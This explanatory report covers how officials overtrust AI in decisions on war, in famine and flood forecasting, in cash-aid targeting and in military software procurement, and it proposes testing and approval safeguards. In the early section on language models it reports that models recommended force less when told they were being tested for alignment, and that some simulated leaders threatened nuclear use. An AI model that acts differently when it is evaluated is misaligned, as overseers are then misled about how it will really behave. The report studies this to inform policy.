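Some leaders and advisers may ask a language model what to do, and researchers have begun to test what it would recommend. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini whether to order an invasion in five scenarios modelled on recent wars, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was about 35. A high chance of victory raised it by 23 points and high domestic support by 26. Each of the negative consequences, such as military deaths or international condemnation, lowered it by only about 5 to 10 points, with civilian deaths lowering it the least.

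An inflated forecast of success could encourage the ministers who read it to go to war. If staff also put the forecast into a language model, the model would probably recommend force more strongly, and ministers might mistake its recommendation for independent support.

Newer models look more cautious. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy, and the average was 21 out of 100. The chance of success was still the most important factor for 17 of the 20, but civilian deaths now came second on average, ahead of domestic support. The two studies worded the choices differently, so the change may not be entirely due to the models.

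Chupilkin then added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness fell by 13 points, to 7, with a decline in every model. Civilian deaths became the most important factor for 12 models, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. An official who saw only the answers to an announced ethics test would expect more restraint than the same models showed without the announcement.

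Models can also give different answers when asked the same question again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on expert-written scenarios about nuclear policy, asking every question five times with the options in shuffled order. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. The share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models, and nearly all of these answers were threats. An adviser who asks only once sees a single confident recommendation, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

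Models' advice also varies with the country they are advising. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that older models often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. These differences could reflect the countries' different situations, as Jensen and colleagues point out, so they are not necessarily errors.

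In longer simulations for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had models lead opposing states through nuclear crises. Their 30 possible moves ranged from proposing a ceasefire to all-out nuclear war. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, models under pressure sometimes reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew. An adviser that behaved this way would be a poor guide to settlements that can prevent a war.

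All these tests were artificial, in that the model received a few lines of information and chose from a fixed set of answers. They show tendencies in the model's advice, but not whether leaders would follow it, because no leaders took part.

### How AI could help to prevent a war

The same tools could make a government more careful. Staff could apply Chupilkin's method to their own war plan, changing one assumption at a time, such as the chance of success or the length of the war, to see which one the model's recommendation depends on. If the recommendation changed from war to peace when the expected length rose from two weeks to three months, ministers would know to question that estimate. Staff could also have a model argue the enemy's side or propose options that nobody had raised. These uses could help even if the model is wrong, as long as people take its objections seriously.

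AI might also help leaders understand an adversary. Renic cites the scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, who argue that combining AI's analysis with human emotional understanding could build empathy in a nuclear crisis. If each side mistakes the other's defensive moves for preparations to attack, an adviser who suggests the innocent explanation could be valuable.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz gives arguments that AI could weaken or strengthen strategic stability, and finds no empirical evidence that could settle the question. Faster analysis might pressure leaders to decide quickly. But if software recognised a missile launch sooner, or exposed a false warning, leaders would have more time to think. Horowitz also doubts that armed forces would carelessly automate their nuclear systems, because they want weapons that work and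 that they can control.

Horowitz expects the main danger to change over time. When a technology is new, people may trust it too much. After some accidents they may trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations should come closer to its real performance. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. A future officer who had learned only to distrust machines could repeat the mistake of the crew of the USS Vincennes, who rejected a correct reading.

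## Decisions about humanitarian aid

Aid agencies and donors use AI to forecast hunger, floods and displacement, to map damage after disasters, and to choose who receives aid. The people who rely on these systems are seldom the ones harmed when the systems are wrong. If an agency trusts a bad forecast, it may spend its money in one district while families go hungry in another, and those families may never learn that a model influenced the decision.

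### Forecasting hunger and floods

*Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) reports that 266 million people in 47 countries faced high levels of acute food insecurity in 2025. It describes models trained on data from 80 countries to forecast, three to nine months ahead, how experts would rate each area on a five-phase scale that ends in famine. The models were fairly good at forecasting whether an area would be in "crisis" (phase 3) or worse. They did not reliably forecast "emergency" (phase 4) or which areas were about to deteriorate, because the data contained too few such cases.

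Accuracy also varied widely by country, mainly depending on how common crises were. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.89 across all countries but only 0.43 for Nigeria, although more than 11,000 of the test cases came from there. An official in Abuja who saw only the overall score would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy in Nigeria.

The model lacks data on some causes of hunger. Its displacement figures are national totals, so they do not show which districts people have fled to. None of its inputs records whether a government or militia is about to block aid, yet Machefer and colleagues attribute the recent famines in Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Gaza ultimately to political decisions.

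Officials could also mistake the model's most predictive inputs for the most important causes of a crisis and spend money on the wrong problem. The local level of food prices was the most useful input for forecasting, but it had no detectable effect on whether a crisis followed three months later. Sudden increases in conflict were among the least useful inputs, but they raised the probability of a crisis by 1.7 or 4.9 percentage points, depending on the source of the conflict data.

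Google runs an AI system that issues flood forecasts in more than 80 countries. Its developers reported in 2024 that it was reliable for extreme floods. Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, rescored it under stricter rules. The developers had counted a success if the real and simulated rivers each crossed their own flood thresholds within two days of each other. Li and colleagues required both to cross the real river's threshold on the same day.

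| Size of flood | Floods missed, original rules | Warnings that were false, original rules | Floods missed, strict rules | Warnings that were false, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| Once in 50 years | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| Once in 100 years | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

The strict rules are harsh because they count a warning that is off by one day as both a false alarm and a missed flood. But even under the original rules, the system missed about two-thirds of ten-year floods. These figures are for estimates of the river's current state, which should be easier to produce than forecasts. Google has since developed a second version that can forecast further ahead.

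The system still did better than GloFAS, the main public global alternative, so it may be valuable where people have no other warning. That result doesn't justify replacing a good local service with it. Owen's *Keeping humans in the loop improves flood forecasting* describes a 2026 study in which the system that human forecasters use at an American river forecast centre generally beat machine learning, especially for forecasts further ahead. When a forecast misses a flood, people living by the river lose their chance to leave, and after several false alarms they may ignore a correct warning.

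### When to act on a forecast

An agency does not need to be sure of a disaster before it acts. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, gives a rule that goes back to the 1950s: act when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss. For aid, the loss should include only what the action would prevent:

Act if probability > cost of action ÷ avoidable loss

Suppose moving grain and livestock to high ground before a flood costs 1 million dollars and prevents a loss of 4 million if the flood comes. The threshold for acting is then a flood probability of 1 ÷ 4, or 25 per cent. A model gives a probability of 35 per cent, so the agency acts. But when this model gives 35 per cent, floods follow only 20 per cent of the time, which is below the threshold.

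| True chance of a flood | Average loss prevented | Cost of action | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $1.4 million | $1 million | Gain of $400,000 |
| 25% | $1 million | $1 million | Break even |
| 20% | $800,000 | $1 million | Loss of $200,000 |

The agency expects to gain 400,000 dollars each time it acts, but loses 200,000 on average. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) calls this taking a forecast "at face value", which means comparing it with the threshold without knowing how reliable it is. If the agency had a record of the model's past forecasts, it could correct the 35 per cent forecast to 20 per cent and decide not to act. If the model instead gave 20 per cent when the true probability was 35, the agency would do nothing and forgo an average gain of 400,000 dollars.

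Many forecasting systems do not yet have such a record. *CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) presents a system that gives weekly probabilities of food crisis, emergency and famine for 43 countries. The C in its name stands for "calibrated", but Pedersen says this is a design goal, "not a demonstrated property". An official who knew only the name might take its percentages at face value. Pedersen has promised to check every forecast publicly, which would in time show how far to trust them.

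Even a perfectly calibrated forecast will produce many false alarms. If the agency acts whenever the probability reaches 25 per cent, three out of four actions taken at that threshold will be in vain, and the policy will still break even. *Managing basis risks effectively* (Thompson and Gibbins, 2026) therefore distinguishes between bad luck, when an unlikely outcome happens, and a model whose probabilities are wrong. The agency cannot tell from a single false alarm which of the two occurred. In the example, it would need around 70 forecasts of 35 per cent to have a good chance of discovering that the true figure was 20 per cent.

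Evidence that seasonal forecasts are beneficial builds up slowly, because a region may have only one rainy season a year. MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd (2021), in *Playing the long game*, simulated sequences of disasters and forecasts and found that an agency might plausibly have to wait more than a decade to be reasonably sure of a benefit, even when the forecasts were useful. Officials who expect results within a three-year grant may abandon a good system after a few unlucky years.

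The estimate of avoidable loss can also be too optimistic. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) reports that each dollar of early action yields "up to" 7 dollars in avoided losses and other benefits, but it reports only 3.5 dollars for animal feed handed out before the peak of Kenya's 2017 drought. If these were the losses prevented when a disaster comes, early action would be justified when the chance of disaster was above about 14 per cent under the first figure and 29 per cent under the second. A forecast of 20 per cent would then justify action only under the first. An official who used the first figure when the second was correct would act too often, even if they trusted the forecast exactly as much as it deserved.

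Acting earlier can usually prevent more harm, but it relies on a less certain forecast. The rule also needs a monetary value for everything at stake, including lives, and MacLeod and colleagues note that agencies may leave out whatever they cannot price. If agencies leave out deaths, they underestimate the avoidable loss and set the threshold for acting too high.

### Famine warnings that went unheeded

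Failing to act on a sound warning can do much more harm than acting on a false one. In Somalia, food-security analysts began warning of a serious crisis in 2010, but donors greatly increased their funding only after the UN declared a famine in July 2011. Researchers later estimated that about 258,000 people had died, around half of them young children. The warnings came mainly from human analysts, but donors could be just as slow to act on a good AI forecast.

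Distrust of the warnings probably explains only part of the delay. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of southern Somalia and had banned many aid agencies, and donors feared breaking counter-terrorism laws. Some officials may have believed the warnings and still judged that they could not act on them.

Money for early action is also scarce. Machefer and colleagues report that arrangements for acting ahead of crises received only 1 per cent of international humanitarian assistance in 2025. According to the London research institute Chatham House, such schemes released $111 million of the $248 million set aside in 2024 and reached 17 million people. Some of the agreed triggers may never have been reached, so the unspent money does not show that anyone ignored a warning. Chatham House also reports that late payments sometimes undermined early action.

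Overselling a forecast can lead to distrust later. Thompson and Gibbins surveyed 28 people who work on disaster response and interviewed six. Several said it was hard to explain why a scheme had paid out when no disaster came, or had not paid out when one did. Both kinds of failure reduced trust. The sample was too small to show how common this is, but donors who expect a forecast to be nearly always right will be disappointed even by a good one.

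### Mapping damage from images

Software can estimate which buildings a disaster has damaged by comparing satellite images taken before and after it. The paper *HASTE* (2026) describes one such platform and its use after the 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, Hawaii. Images became available at 9 am, and by 1 pm the team had delivered a map that marked 1,700 buildings as damaged. The map was about 97 per cent accurate. It identified 99 per cent of the damaged buildings, and 96 per cent of the buildings it marked were damaged. If those rates held across the town, the map wrongly marked about 70 undamaged buildings and missed fewer than 20 damaged ones.

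The same platform had much more trouble in Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa, because cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings in the images of Black River. If, for example, 40 per cent of the 45,000 visible buildings were damaged, the map would show 18,000 damaged buildings. If the hidden buildings were damaged at the same rate, the map would miss another 26,000. An official who assumed the hidden buildings were undamaged would send too little help to the families in them. The platform guards against this by marking hidden buildings as unknown and reporting margins of error.

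Accuracy figures from different mapping systems are hard to compare. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) finds that researchers define the task inconsistently and that current testing methods have theoretical flaws. Burned-out houses are also probably easier to recognise from above than houses with cracked walls, so the result from Lahaina may not apply to an earthquake. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026) reports that AI models can also invent damage when the user names a place in the request.

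### Cash aid in Togo

When Togo went into lockdown in 2020, its government wanted to send cash to poor people but had no register of them. It began with informal workers around the capital, whom it identified from the voter roll. To reach poorer people in the countryside, it worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a group of researchers. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes and tests their method for choosing recipients.

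The researchers first used wealth estimates based on satellite images to find the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative areas. They then surveyed thousands of phone subscribers and matched the answers to each person's phone-use records. With this data, they trained a model to score other subscribers' poverty from their phone use. The programme had enough money to pay 29 per cent of people in the chosen cantons, so it aimed to pay the poorest.

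The researchers compared this method with the alternatives, both for the rural programme and in a simulation of a national one.

| Method | Poorest 29% left out, rural programme | Poorest 29% left out, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
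| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Best choice of occupation | 59% | 48% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Short poverty questionnaire | No data | 40% |
| Full means test | Not applicable | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

Targeting aid with phone data left out 4 to 21 per cent fewer of the poorest people than the two geographic methods the government was considering. It left out 9 to 35 per cent more than the asset index, questionnaire and means test, which would have needed a full social registry. These are relative changes, and the 21 per cent is a fall from 67 to 53 per cent in the share of the poorest people left out. A minister who heard only that AI had cut errors by a fifth might not realise that it still missed more than half of the poorest people.

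Neither comparison is perfect. In the rural programme, the researchers had no consumption data, so they judged poverty by an estimate that captured about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. The national simulation used a freshly calibrated means test, but real ones become less accurate as they age. A means test would also have needed a registry that did not exist, and the government had no time to build one during a pandemic. Given those constraints, using the phone data seems to have been sensible.

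The model could not score people without phones. In a 2018–19 survey, 33 per cent of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of rural men. Aiken and colleagues found that the model was not systematically more likely to exclude women wrongly, but they could test this only for households with phone records. Women left out because they had no phone were therefore not counted among the model's errors.

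Many others never reached the selection stage, because only about 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register and 72 per cent of those succeeded. If the model then selected 47 per cent of the poorest registrants, about 14 per cent of the poorest eligible people would have received money. This figure is rough, because the rates may differ for the very poor, but it suggests that better publicity and simpler registration could have helped at least as much as a better model.

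The method also needs recent data. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments that reached the intended people fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which nearly cancelled the method's advantage over geographic targeting.

### What later studies found

Phone data did less well in southern Bangladesh, where *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of identifying the poor among about 5,000 households. Phone data identified 32 per cent of roughly the poorest fifth, compared with 52 per cent for a means test, 26 per cent for selection by the community, and 21 per cent for random selection. One likely reason is that the area was small and most people in it were similarly poor.

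A less accurate method can still do more good if it is cheaper. The researchers estimated how much each method would improve people's lives for the same total budget, counting a dollar as worth more to a poorer family. In Bangladesh, the means test achieved 58.5 per cent of the benefit of perfect targeting, and phone data achieved 45.1 per cent. In Togo, where surveying each household cost more, phone data did slightly better than the means test, at 68.1 per cent compared with 65.7 per cent. Phone data is most attractive when a programme has little money for each household it screens.

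The phone method is better at identifying long-term poverty than hunger. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with survey answers in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was between 0.20 and 0.59 for household assets but only 0.04 to 0.17 for food security. Even at 0.17, the predictions accounted for only about 3 per cent of the differences in food security between people. An agency that chose phone data for a famine because it had worked for poverty in Togo would be overtrusting it.

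Even for poverty, the ranking is far from certain. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, describes a study in Afghanistan in which phone data would rank a very poor household below a better-off one 68 per cent of the time. A method based on assets was only slightly better, at 73 per cent, and random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

Phone data may not show whether aid worked. J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys* describes a trial in Togo in which 27,673 people received cash immediately and 21,410 did not receive it during the study. The effects estimated from phone data did not match those estimated from surveys. A model that can sort people by wealth at one moment may not detect small changes in their lives a few months later.

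### Whether aid staff defer to models

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether aid staff defer to AI. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Global study highlights ‘Shadow AI’ as humanitarian workers outpace organizations* surveyed 2,539 aid workers in 144 countries and found that 93 per cent had tried AI, while only 8 per cent of organisations had integrated it. Access Now's *Buyer beware* also finds that much of the adoption comes from individual workers using language models for daily tasks. Many staff therefore probably use AI without agreed rules for checking it, but these findings do not show how often they accept wrong answers.

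In some programmes, staff have few chances to defer to a model. Togo's system was almost entirely digital, so nobody had to decide whether to accept each applicant's score. Officials' trust in the model mattered earlier, when they chose to use it and decided how people could register.

The closest evidence comes from three experiments on public-sector decisions, with between 605 and 1,345 participants each, in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, but were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. If aid workers behave the same way, one who suspects a minority of exaggerating its poverty might accept a score that makes a family from that minority ineligible for aid, but question a score that makes the family eligible.

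## Testing claims before a system is approved

Officials in Togo relied on the poverty model mainly when they chose it, before it had scored anyone. Ministers and senior commanders are in a similar position with military software. Approval may be the last time they look closely at a system, so it is a good time to catch inflated claims about it.

### Five questions about a 92 per cent claim

Suppose a vendor offers a defence ministry software that finds weapons stores in satellite photographs. The minister receives this briefing:

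> The software is 92 per cent accurate at identifying weapons stores. It can search a province in a day, a job that would take five analysts four months. It will save civilian lives by making strikes more precise.

Before approving anything, the minister should ask, in this order:

1. Compared with what?
2. Who measured it?
3. On which cases?
4. Which errors did they count?
5. What result would stop the purchase?

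In this example, the software correctly classified 920 of the 1,000 photographs the vendor used. The ministry's analysts correctly classified 928 of them, so the software is slightly less accurate than current practice. In Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of policy advice for the Australian government, the law professor Ashley Deeks recommends that states hesitate to deploy systems that are no more accurate than people. One reason is that an adversary may forgive a human mistake more readily than a machine's.

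Deeks was writing about decisions to go to war, and the advice is probably too strict for a first search of photographs. If the ministry cannot spare five analysts for four months, most of the province will go unsearched without the software. It would be most useful to compare analysts who have the software with analysts who don't, because that is the choice the ministry faces.

The vendor chose the photographs it used to measure the 92 per cent. It may have adjusted the software until the results on those photographs were good, which is easy to do without intending to cheat. An outside tester would use photographs that the developers had never seen.

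All the photographs showed buildings in another region in clear weather. The minister should also check that the test covered the job the software will do. Probasco and colleagues describe early products based on language models that vendors presented as an all-purpose "battle buddy", able to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to a vehicle. Operators are likely to use such a product for tasks that nobody has tested it on. If the vendor's software also drafts strike plans, the 92 per cent figure does not measure the quality of those plans.

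The single figure combines two kinds of error. The software missed 56 of the 400 weapons stores and wrongly flagged 24 of the 600 other buildings. A missed store might lead to the deaths of soldiers, and a wrong flag might lead to the deaths of people in the building, so the minister needs both numbers.

Finally, the ministry should decide what result would stop the purchase before it sees any results. Probasco and colleagues retell the story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own empire, but the prophecy would have looked correct whichever side won. A claim that software "will make strikes more precise" is almost as hard to refute unless someone sets a pass mark. If the ministry had decided beforehand to reject any software that wrongly flagged more than 3 per cent of ordinary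 buildings, it would have rejected this one, which flagged 4 per cent.

With the answers included, the briefing might read:

The software is meant to help analysts find weapons stores in the border province. Its vendor tested it on 1,000 clear photographs from another region, where it found 344 of 400 weapons stores and wrongly flagged 24 of 600 other buildings. The ministry's analysts, working without the software, found 340 stores in the same photographs and wrongly flagged 12 buildings. The province has 20,000 buildings, and analysts estimate that about 200 are weapons stores. If the software did as well there as in the test, it would flag 964 buildings, of which 172 would be weapons stores, and miss 28 stores. Only 12 of the test photographs showed schools or hospitals. The software flagged none of them, but a test this small cannot rule out an error rate of 22 per cent for such buildings.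 Nobody has tested the software in cloudy weather, against camouflage or with analysts using it, and there is no evidence yet on whether it would reduce civilian deaths.

This version takes about a minute to read and shows that only about 18 per cent of the flags would be right. The minister may still want the software to narrow the search.

The 18 per cent figure depends on the analysts' estimate of 200 weapons stores. If there were 1,000, the figure would rise to just over half. The test also leaves the rate of wrong flags uncertain. It could plausibly be from about 3 to 6 per cent, or roughly 500 to 1,200 wrong flags across the province.

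### How large a test must be

The 22 per cent in the rewritten briefing comes from a simple calculation. If a system's true error rate is *p*, its chance of getting *n* independent cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95 per cent standard, is the one that would give a perfect score only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

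The approximation is good for large tests and a little too high for small ones. For 12 cases it gives 25 per cent, but the exact figure is 22. If the province had 300 schools and hospitals, software that passed the vendor's test could still flag as many as 66 of them.

| Error rate the test should rule out | Cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 30 |
| 5% | About 60 |
| 1% | About 300 |
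| 0.1% | About 3,000 |

To show that the software wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of schools and hospitals, testers need to run it on about 300 of them, and it must classify every one correctly. Thousands of correctly classified barns would not help, because barns may be much easier to tell from weapons stores.

The cases must also be independent. A test with 30 photographs of each of ten schools is closer to ten cases than to 300, because if one school's high wall causes the software to misidentify it, the software will probably make the same mistake in all 30 photographs of that school.

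Even a test on 300 separate schools could leave out the ones most at risk. A ministry can protect the schools it knows about by putting them on a no-strike list. Schools missing from the list are in greater danger, like the one in Minab, which US records still showed as a military site. Testers should therefore deliberately include schools in former barracks and other places with outdated records, and report the results for them separately.

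A test that allows no errors can reject good software. If the true error rate is 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the ministry's limit, the software still has a 45 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 300 cases. The ministry could instead test about 630 cases and allow up to two errors. Passing that test would also rule out an error rate above 1 per cent, and the same software would pass about 87 per cent of the time.

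Repeated attempts make it more likely that software will pass by luck. Software with a true error rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score on 300 cases. If the vendor submits ten new versions with the same error rate, and each is tested on 300 new cases, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 40 per cent. The minister should ask how many versions failed before this one passed.

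Testing a system on schools takes less work than testing it on weapons stores, because the locations of schools aren't secret. If an analyst needed half an hour to confirm what each building was, checking 300 buildings would take 150 hours, or about four weeks for one person.

### Independent evaluation

The Army's assessment of the Patriot in 1991 was unreliable partly because the office that ran the programme supplied most of the assessors. An independent evaluator should have no stake in the sale, choose the test cases and have access to the system. Deeks recommends contracts that let a defence ministry see a contractor's data, training process and known limitations.

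Independent tests have sometimes stopped a purchase. In the early 1980s the US Army was buying the Sergeant York, a radar-guided gun meant to protect tanks from aircraft. In 1983 Congress created an independent testing office inside the Pentagon, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun in 1985 after disappointing results in realistic tests, although the government had already spent about $1.8 billion on it. The case shows that such tests can change a decision even when a great deal of money and reputation is at stake, though one case cannot show how often they do.

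Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the same office's funding by two-thirds. Congress has protected some related work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the law bars the secretary from eliminating certain red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, if they support operational testing.

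A favourable test may also increase overtrust if the evaluator reports only that the system passed, as the West Point cadets' response to a "tested" adviser suggests. Every report of the result should therefore include the test conditions and error counts.

Evaluation doesn't have to take years. An evaluator could keep a secret collection of labelled cases and test each new version on it in a few hours, fast enough for even the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models. The cases would have to change from time to time, because developers can learn about a secret test from repeated results. Assembling the first collection would take the most time, especially if someone has to visit the buildings.

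### Trials against current practice

A laboratory test measures the software alone. To learn whether it helps analysts, a ministry could give it to randomly chosen teams, then later check the findings of teams with and without it against what was actually there. A cheaper option is a shadow trial, in which the software runs alongside the existing process and nobody acts on its findings. This puts no civilians at risk, but it does not show how analysts would respond to the software.

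How users respond to a system's output can decide whether the system helps. American clinics began using software that marks possible cancers on mammograms in 1998. Joshua Fenton and colleagues compared 43 clinics in 2007 and found that adopting the software led to more false alarms and biopsies, with no clear gain in the number of cancers detected. Clinics kept adopting it anyway, and most were using it within a few years. A field comparison can show that a product is disappointing without changing what people buy, which is a good reason to agree in advance on which results would stop adoption.

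Delay does harm too, and an official can roughly estimate how much. Suppose good software would prevent one wrongful strike a month, while bad software would cause three a month and go undetected for a year. A four-month trial leads to four more wrongful strikes if the software is good, and avoids 36 if it is bad and the trial reveals this. The trial is worthwhile if the chance that the software is bad exceeds 10 per cent (4 ÷ 40). These numbers are invented, but to do the calculation officials have to state how likely they think failure is. Skipping the trial could be the better choice if, for example, the software was for air defence and cities were already under missile attack.

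### Limited approval with an expiry date

A ministry could grant limited approval instead of requiring a long trial or allowing unlimited use. It could approve the software for six months, only in the border province and only for the first search of photographs. The approval would lapse unless new evidence met the agreed standard.

CSET recommends something similar for military units, which would need regular certification to keep using these systems and would share performance figures with testers. In Erskine's collection, the engineers Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams propose that a risk assessment name the events that trigger a new one. For the software in the briefing, these events might include a new version, a move to another region, the first snow, or evidence that the enemy has begun to disguise its stores.

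There seems to be no published study of whether expiry dates change decisions about military AI. One relevant case from medicine is Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, which US regulators approved in 2011 on condition that its maker run a further trial. The trial found no benefit in 2019, but the approval did not lapse automatically, and regulators did not withdraw it until 2023. With an expiry date, the maker would have had to justify keeping the drug on sale, instead of regulators having to justify removing it.

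Limited approval is attractive mainly because it adds little delay at the start, but staff have to repeat the assessment later, possibly in the middle of a war. Units may by then have reorganised their work around the software, and few commanders would want to lose it during a battle. A ministry could allow a short extension if a named commander signed for it after seeing the record of errors. Too many extensions would turn the limited approval into a permanent one.

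### Tracking harm after approval

Some errors will appear only in use, so a system should be approved only if there is a plan to look for them. Tracking civilian harm in Afghanistan led commanders to change their practices. That makes tracking the best-supported of these measures, although AI was not involved. Deeks suggests using military reviews of civilian casualties as a model for reviewing AI errors. CSET wants each unit to have an officer who records the system's flaws and its users' mistakes.

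Tracking does not delay a system's introduction, but it needs investigators, and the Pentagon has been cutting its civilian-protection staff. Tracking also cannot replace earlier tests, because it finds errors only after they have killed people, and rare errors take a long time to show up. If investigators checked 100 strikes and found that none had killed a civilian, the true rate of strikes that kill civilians could still be as high as 3 in 100.

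Even a good track record may reveal little about how reliable a system's advice is on whether to go to war. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, contrast such advice with cryptography. When a code fails, the enemy reads the messages and acts on them, so the code's users can discover the failure. After a pre-emptive strike, nobody can find out what the other state would have done if left alone. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, add that a realistic test may be impossible until leaders have made their decisions and seen the consequences.

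Müller and colleagues still call for rigorous testing before deployment, and parts of such a system can be tested. The ministry could check how well the system counts tanks near a border or detects that field hospitals have moved forward. The ministry could then approve it for those tasks but not for estimating the chance of victory.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, but not decision-support AI in general. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them, and a substantial change to a system requires a new review. Testers must show that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy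 who adapts.

This directive would cover a missile that could choose among several buildings by itself, but not software that recommended one of the buildings to an analyst, even if the analyst nearly always agreed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems. Their proposals include mandatory legal reviews of these systems and a named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target. They also want purchasing standards that require vendors to declare where a system's workings cannot be interpreted.

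CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that selects targets and directs the weapons. But its proposed wording still refers to selecting and engaging targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Read literally, that excludes software whose recommendations a person must approve, which is where overtrust occurs. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would treat AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders. It also notes that the directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition.

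Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive as a Pentagon official, is less worried. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he says the directive was written to adapt to new technologies and expects the military to insist on reliable weapons. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. Assigning that responsibility does not give operators any information about how often the tool is wrong.

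Putting every decision-support system through the directive's senior reviews would be impractical, since Maven alone has many functions and is updated often. A better rule would probably apply the strictest tests to functions that propose targets or estimate civilian harm, and lighter tests to functions that order spare parts.

### US rules in late 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. Both deadlines have passed, but no updated directive seems to have been published by early December. The memorandum states that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", but it does not specify what evidence is needed to support such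 a claim about a system.

A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and asked what would offset those risks if the new version shortened testing. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology might be outdated within six months. His prediction supports frequent reviews, but it could also be used to excuse having no firm standard.

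Congress has acted on testing more generally through its defence act for fiscal year 2026, which created a team to develop a standard framework for assessing the military's AI models. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, ARI, an advocacy group that supported the provision, says it expects this to make evaluation systematic. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing before the framework is ready.

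Proposals for the 2027 act go further. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would write the directive's review process into law, require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The House draft gives the Pentagon more discretion, although the House Armed Services Committee proposed a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that the proposals before Congress still leave important gaps in protecting civilians.

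The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on the Pentagon's operational test office, a repository for test and evaluation, and an alternative testing route for some programmes. Congress had not yet passed any of these proposals into law.

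### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The Political Declaration of 2023 covers more than the directive because it applies to military AI in general, including decision-support systems. Its training clause says that people who use these systems or approve their use should understand their capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements suited to the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Because it includes people who approve a system's use, the clause applies to commanders as well as operators. Another clause calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life. But the declaration is not legally binding, and each government decides how much training or testing is enough.

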